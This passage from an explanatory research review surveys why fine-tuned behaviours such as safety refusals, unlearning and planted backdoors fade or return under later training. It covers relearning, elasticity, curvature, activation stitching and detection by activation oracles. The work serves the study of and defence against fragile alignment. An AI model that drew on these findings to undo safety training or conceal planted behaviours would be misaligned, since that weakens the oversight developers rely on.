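In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on image classifiers, which are small enough for researchers to train an oracle. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and then made it forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual pictures because an oracle can recognise ordinary aeroplanes without having seen those particular pictures. The oracle classified slightly under half of the unusual ones correctly.

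Several unlearning methods reduced the network's accuracy on the forgotten pictures to about the oracle's level. The researchers then fine-tuned each network on only the retained pictures. The oracle's accuracy on the forgotten pictures hardly changed, but that of some unlearned networks rose to nearly 100%. Those networks had hardly moved from their original weights. Methods that also penalised large weights moved the network further, and its accuracy recovered less.

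The researchers also checked whether a barrier separated the two models. They mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions,

θ(a) = (1 − a)θ_original + aθ_unlearned

and measured accuracy as a went from 0 to 1. If accuracy stays high all the way, the models are linearly connected, the property that Kirk discussed in fine-tuned copies of BERT. Networks that relearned easily were connected to the original. The oracle was not, and neither were the more resistant networks.

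Siddiqui and colleagues designed unlearning methods around distance and around barriers to find out which produces resistance to relearning. One method adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the network by training it on the retained pictures. Another directly rewards distance from the original model. Networks from both methods resisted relearning far better than those from existing methods. A third method, designed to create a barrier between the original and unlearned models, produced a larger barrier than the other methods but only a small distance, and its networks were less resistant. Distance therefore predicted resistance better than barriers did.

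But distance can't be the whole explanation, because it depends on how the weights are scaled. The two-weight models A and B are about 9 units apart yet have identical outputs, so a large change in the weights doesn't necessarily remove anything. The noise probably worked because it destroyed stored information that the repair didn't rebuild, much as in UNDO. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures, so general damage may explain some of their advantage.

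A behaviour can also return while the change that removed it is still in place, as refusal did in Glass and colleagues' steered models, where the weight edit stayed intact. Distance also doesn't measure the shape of a change, such as the rank of an adapter, which seems to affect durability too.

Language models show one other sign that unlearning changes weights only slightly. Rounding an unlearned model's weights to fewer bits can restore what it had forgotten. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that each weight in a large model changes so little during unlearning that rounding returns many of them to their old values. Rounding didn't restore what their image classifiers had forgotten, although the classifiers relearned it easily.

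### The pull of earlier training

The distance explanation treats the original model as a place that training can return to, and another explanation adds that something pulls the model there. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives such a pull from data compression. Software can use a language model's predictions to compress text. A passage to which the model gives probability p then takes about −log₂ p bits, so a passage with a probability of one in eight takes 3 bits. Training a model to predict its data better is therefore the same as training it to compress that data better.

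Suppose a model of limited size has to compress a very large pretraining set and a small alignment set. The large set contributes most of the total length, so the model does best by giving it most of its capacity. Ji and colleagues prove that when a still smaller third set joins them, compression of the alignment data worsens much faster than compression of the pretraining data:

rate for alignment data ≈ k × rate for pretraining data

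where k is the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set, and the relation holds up to a constant factor. With 10,000 times as much pretraining data, the alignment data suffer on the order of 10,000 times as much. The paper compares this to two springs in a row, where the same force stretches the weaker one further. It calls the tendency elasticity.

The formula includes only the sizes of the datasets, so it leaves out any effect of the alignment method. It also leaves out the order of training, because the proof treats the model as if it had learned all three sets together. But order clearly mattered when Lu and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. The proof also assumes that the probabilities of different texts follow a particular kind of distribution.

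One of the paper's experiments tested whether models return to earlier behaviour more easily than they learn later behaviour. The researchers saved a model at three points during SFT and collected responses from each version. They trained later versions on responses from earlier ones, and earlier versions on responses from later ones. Training on the earlier version's responses gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. However, the two directions used different target texts, so the lower loss may only mean that the earlier version wrote more predictable text.

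In a more informative experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 unsafe answers or negative reviews. More of the initial training raised the starting score, but the score then fell faster and ended lower. The higher starting score alone would explain a larger fall, but not a lower final score. The initial fall was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, trained on more text. Both results fit the theory, but the study of 15 planted backdoors found no reliable effect of model size.

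*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that a model's large early training phases determine its dominant behaviour, and that alignment is a shallow displacement from it. If so, later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, should move the model partly back. To test this directly, the researchers used the training history to define a reversion direction in activation space, then measured the cosine between that direction and the change fine-tuning produced.

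The cosine between the movement and the reversion direction was 0.429 after the first update and 0.647 by step 20. The share of the movement's squared length along that direction (the cosine squared) therefore rose from about 18% to 42%. All 24 measured cosines exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions.

Random directions are a weak baseline, because any two are almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Activations vary mostly along a few directions, so two unrelated changes could both follow those and have a high cosine similarity. Fine-tuning a model with a different history would give a better baseline.

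An intervention provides stronger evidence. Blocking movement along the reversion direction during fine-tuning lowered the cosine at step 100 from 0.648 to −0.211 and the rate of harmful answers from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss on the new task. So movement in this direction contributed to the loss of safety. The researchers don't claim that it is the only direction that matters for safety.

### What earlier alignment leaves behind

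Pretraining isn't the only part of a model's history that can affect later training. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, analyse how SFT changes S, the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. They find two terms, a rebound force that depends on the model and a driving force that depends on the new training data. In the simplest version, which ignores how training on one token affects the prediction of others,

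change in S ∝ S(1 − S)(R + D)

R = −S Σ p₊(i)² + (1 − S) Σ p₋(i)²

D = Σ (p₊(i) − p₋(i)) q(i)

p₊(i) is the probability that the next token is i given that the answer turns out aligned, and p₋(i) is the probability given that it does not. q(i) is the probability of token i in the training data, R is the rebound, and D is the drive.

The sums of squares measure how little the model's answers vary. For the opening word, the first sum is 1 if every refusal starts with the same word and 0.1 if ten words are equally likely. If S is 0.9 and harmful answers have ten equally likely opening words, R is −0.89 for the uniform refusals and −0.08 for the varied ones. So the pull away from alignment is about eleven times as strong for the model that always starts its refusals with the same word.

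The researchers tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to a wide variety of styles. They then trained the models on either harmful answers or Alpaca. Although the models started with the same safety rate, those trained on narrower data lost safety faster in both cases. The extended refusals that withstood ablation are consistent with this, but the study of 15 backdoors found no clear difference between fixed and open-ended responses. Narrowness may matter more for refusals than for backdoors whose triggers never appear in later training data, because those data often include alternatives to the stock refusal phrase.

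The same analysis predicts an effect called rehearsal priming. Earlier alignment can change which tokens the model would use in an aligned answer, and that change can remain after the model no longer tends to give such answers. Aligning the model again should then be quicker.

To test this, Huang, Chen and Dong trained base models towards a behaviour for different numbers of steps, then trained them away from it. They took each model from the point in this reversal where its score was closest to its original level, and trained it towards the behaviour again. Models that had trained for longer in the first stage relearned the behaviour faster, although all the models had about the same score when relearning began. The experiment covered safety, emergent misalignment, and positive and negative film reviews, with three seeds each.

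This compares matched models with different histories, so it bears directly on whether the training route matters. But the models with a longer first stage had also trained more in total. A control group trained for the same number of steps on unrelated text would show how much of the speed came from the extra training. The comparison also varies the length of SFT, not the method. The researchers didn't measure the two forces, and measuring them in a large model would be impractical.

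After benign training has restored an emergently misaligned model to good behaviour, the model can become misaligned again within a few training steps. In He and colleagues' experiment, however, a model whose misalignment had been suppressed became misaligned faster than a never-misaligned model only at first. Priming may therefore affect how quickly a model relearns misalignment early on, but not how misaligned it ends up.

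Elasticity and rehearsal priming are compatible, but they imply different ways of judging a model by its training history. Under elasticity, the main threat to a fine-tuned behaviour is the amount of pretraining, whereas priming implies that every fine-tuning stage matters, including any that later training appears to have undone.

### How sharply behaviour changes

A third explanation concerns the loss surface around the current weights. When later training moves the weights by Δ, the loss on the old behaviour changes by approximately

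change in loss ≈ gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the gradient of that loss and H is its matrix of second derivatives. If the model has learned the behaviour well, g is close to zero and the second term dominates. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) therefore uses the curvature along the direction of fine-tuning as an approximation for forgetting:

curvature along u = uᵀHu / ‖u‖²

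A move of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 if the curvature is 2 and by 0.5 if it is 100. The two-weight models A and B have roughly these curvatures in their steepest directions, so this measure can distinguish models that no test of outputs can, according to the hair-trigger theorem.

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* tested the idea on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers fine-tuned it on mixtures with different shares of new data and pretraining data, then trained it on pretraining data alone and split each step's effect into the two terms above. The curvature term mattered more when new data had made up a larger share of the mixture. The loss surface was sharp specifically along the direction in which the later training moved the model. Training can therefore erase a behaviour even when the gradients for the old and new data don't conflict.

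This may be why ordinary answers weakened De la Fuente and Conmy's planted behaviour less when they were mixed in from the start than when they were added later. But mixing in Alpaca data didn't protect the hidden instruction.

### A path that bends towards the sensitive directions

Sharp directions are dangerous only if training moves along them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on an unrelated task may well start out almost perpendicular to these directions, if safety depends on only a few among billions. The curvature of the new task's loss, it argues, then bends the path towards them.

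A small example shows how. Let a be a weight that safety depends on and b one that it doesn't, both starting at 0. Suppose that the loss for the new task is

L = −b − γab

where γ links the two weights. At the start, the gradient for a is zero, so the first step changes only b. But as b grows, a starts to move too. After a short time t, b is about t and a is about γt²/2. If the loss of safety is ½λa², where λ is the curvature along a, it comes to

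λγ²t⁴ / 8

With λ at 100 and γ at 0.1, the loss of safety rises from 0.125 to 2 between time 1 and time 2, so doubling the training time multiplies that loss by 16.

Springer and colleagues prove that the damage grows at least this fast early in training if three conditions hold. Safety must depend on a few sharp directions, the new task's gradient must start nearly perpendicular to them, and the curvature must link the two, as γ does here. The main proof assumes that the model initially answers every safety prompt exactly right, though a weaker version relaxes this. A defence that removes only the harmful part of the first gradient would miss most of the damage.

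On this account, the method could matter because two models with equal refusal rates could differ in λ or γ, and doubling γ quadruples the damage. But the account doesn't predict which methods produce large values of λ or γ.

The requirement that training start nearly perpendicular to the sharp directions may also be wrong in some cases. In the study of reversion directions, a substantial part of the movement already lay along the reversion direction after one update. The two results don't strictly conflict, because that study measured activations rather than weights, and the reversion direction needn't be one of the sharp ones. Measuring both in the same run would show whether safety loss usually begins with movement along the sharp directions or with a path that curves towards them.

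### Whether new learning can avoid the old behaviour

Curvature describes the damage from a given move. Javidnia (2026), in *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning*, asks how much of the move the new task could do without. Divide the new task's gradient into a part that would disturb the behaviour to be protected and a part that wouldn't. Compatibility is the share of its squared length in the harmless part:

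κ = ‖harmless part‖² / ‖whole gradient‖²

If the gradient is (3, 4) and only the first direction needs protection, κ is 16/25, or 0.64. Javidnia proves that, if the step is small enough, taking only its harmless part makes at least κ/3 of the full step's progress, or about 21% here.

Javidnia trained identical copies of a network on several tasks. The experiments matched the tasks for how much the network could learn from them without any protection, and allowed the same amount of damage to old behaviour in each. The networks retained more new learning from tasks with higher compatibility. This held for image and text tasks and in two kinds of network, but became less reliable with large updates.

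Because the starting network was always the same, the difference must have come from the incoming task. To study the effect of route, a researcher would instead keep the later task fixed and compare different starting models. They could take two models that refuse equally often, treat refusal as the protected behaviour, and compute κ in each for the same fine-tuning data. If one had a much lower κ, ordinary fine-tuning would probably damage its refusal more. The guarantee wouldn't apply, though, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't leave out the harmful part of the gradient.

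### What fine-tuning leaves in place

The mechanism behind an earlier behaviour may also survive fine-tuning. *Representational Inertia* tests for this with activation stitching, which runs a prompt through the early layers of the model from before fine-tuning, then feeds the resulting activations into the later layers of the fine-tuned model.

In most cases the stitched model's output was fluent and resembled the predecessor's behaviour, even though nothing in fine-tuning trains the late layers to handle the predecessor's activations. Safety-tuned models became more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes with more than half of their fine-tuned layers still in use. In other models, this happened only when the stitch was near the end of the network. Stitching also suppressed emergent misalignment and deliberately planted backdoors when the predecessor was free of them.

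Fine-tuning may have changed the late layers as well as the early ones, even if the changes in the late layers could not overcome the old activations. Stitching in the opposite direction, with the fine-tuned model supplying the activations, helps to distinguish this possibility from a change in the early layers alone. Some behaviours needed many more fine-tuned layers to install than to remove.

If late layers still process old activations in the old way, later training might restore an earlier behaviour just by shifting the activations back. The depth at which stitching works is therefore a plausible predictor of durability. But a stitch replaces the activations at every token, which is a far more drastic change than a few training steps. So if an old behaviour returns under a stitch, that is weak evidence that it will return under ordinary fine-tuning.

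### Equal behaviour with different internals

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that different methods of planting the same behaviour leave different traces. They planted three harmless behaviours in two small open models: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They first reported on 54 of the resulting models and later extended the set to 61.

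The researchers used seven training techniques. Three added the behaviour to a finished model, by SFT on example conversations, SFT on synthetic documents, or DPO. Three more did the same with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. The last added the behaviour during the model's original DPO stage. The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the techniques produced each behaviour about equally often. On new prompts, nearly all the resulting models showed the behaviour at a rate within six percentage points of the model that learned it in the original DPO stage.

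The researchers then tried to identify the behaviours from the models' internals. One of their tools, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Success varied widely between techniques, but their ranking depended on the behaviour, the base model and the tool. The most consistent result was that behaviours from the original DPO stage were hard to identify. Retraining with the data in a different order made little difference, though the researchers checked this for only one behaviour.

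Szablewski and colleagues also distilled the models into students built on the other base model. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% in the students. How the teacher had learned the behaviour also affected how easy it was to find in the student. The oracles identified it 5.6% of the time in students of DPO-trained teachers, compared with 28.9% in students of teachers trained on example conversations.

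None of this shows that the behaviours differ in durability. A behaviour could be easy to read because it depends on one strong direction, which might be easy to overwrite or might take a lot of training to weaken.

### Predicting durability or describing it

To predict durability, a measure has to be available before the later training does its damage. The table shows what each one requires.

| Measure | What the tester needs | Available before later training? |
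|---|---|---|
| Distance and connectivity | The original model's weights | Yes |
| Movement along a reversion direction | The training history and at least one later update | No |
| Narrowness of the behaviour | The model's answers or the data that installed it | Yes |
| Curvature and compatibility | A sample of the later training data | Yes |
| Depth at which stitching works | The model from before fine-tuning | Yes |

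Someone who downloads a model often has neither its predecessor nor its training history, and so can only use narrowness, curvature and compatibility to predict whether a behaviour will last. Curvature and compatibility depend on the later training, which a developer who releases weights can't know in advance. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* avoids this problem by reducing curvature along general directions during pretraining, which made the models less sensitive to the kinds of weight change that fine-tuning produces.

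Computing curvature used to be impractical for large models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) introduces a substitute, critical sharpness, which takes fewer than ten forward passes, and applies it to models with seven billion parameters. A variant measures how sharply the loss on one task changes along the update for another. The researchers used this variant to choose how much pretraining data to mix into fine-tuning without trying every mixture. Their method predicts forgetting in general, not how long a refusal or a planted behaviour lasts.

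Siddiqui and colleagues also tested distance beyond the cases that suggested it, and found similar results with a larger network and other image datasets. But all the models they tested were image classifiers. Most of the other evidence comes from the same models that researchers used to develop the explanation.

The models from Szablewski and colleagues would make a good test, because they are public and already matched for behaviour. Researchers could compute each measure for every model, give all the models the same later training at several learning rates, and see which measure best predicted how well the behaviour survived. They would need to choose the measure using two of the behaviours and check it on the third. If behaviours faded equally fast in models with equal curvature, whatever technique had produced those models, a developer could measure the curvature and ignore the technique.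 Otherwise, the training history would still contain information about durability that curvature doesn't capture.
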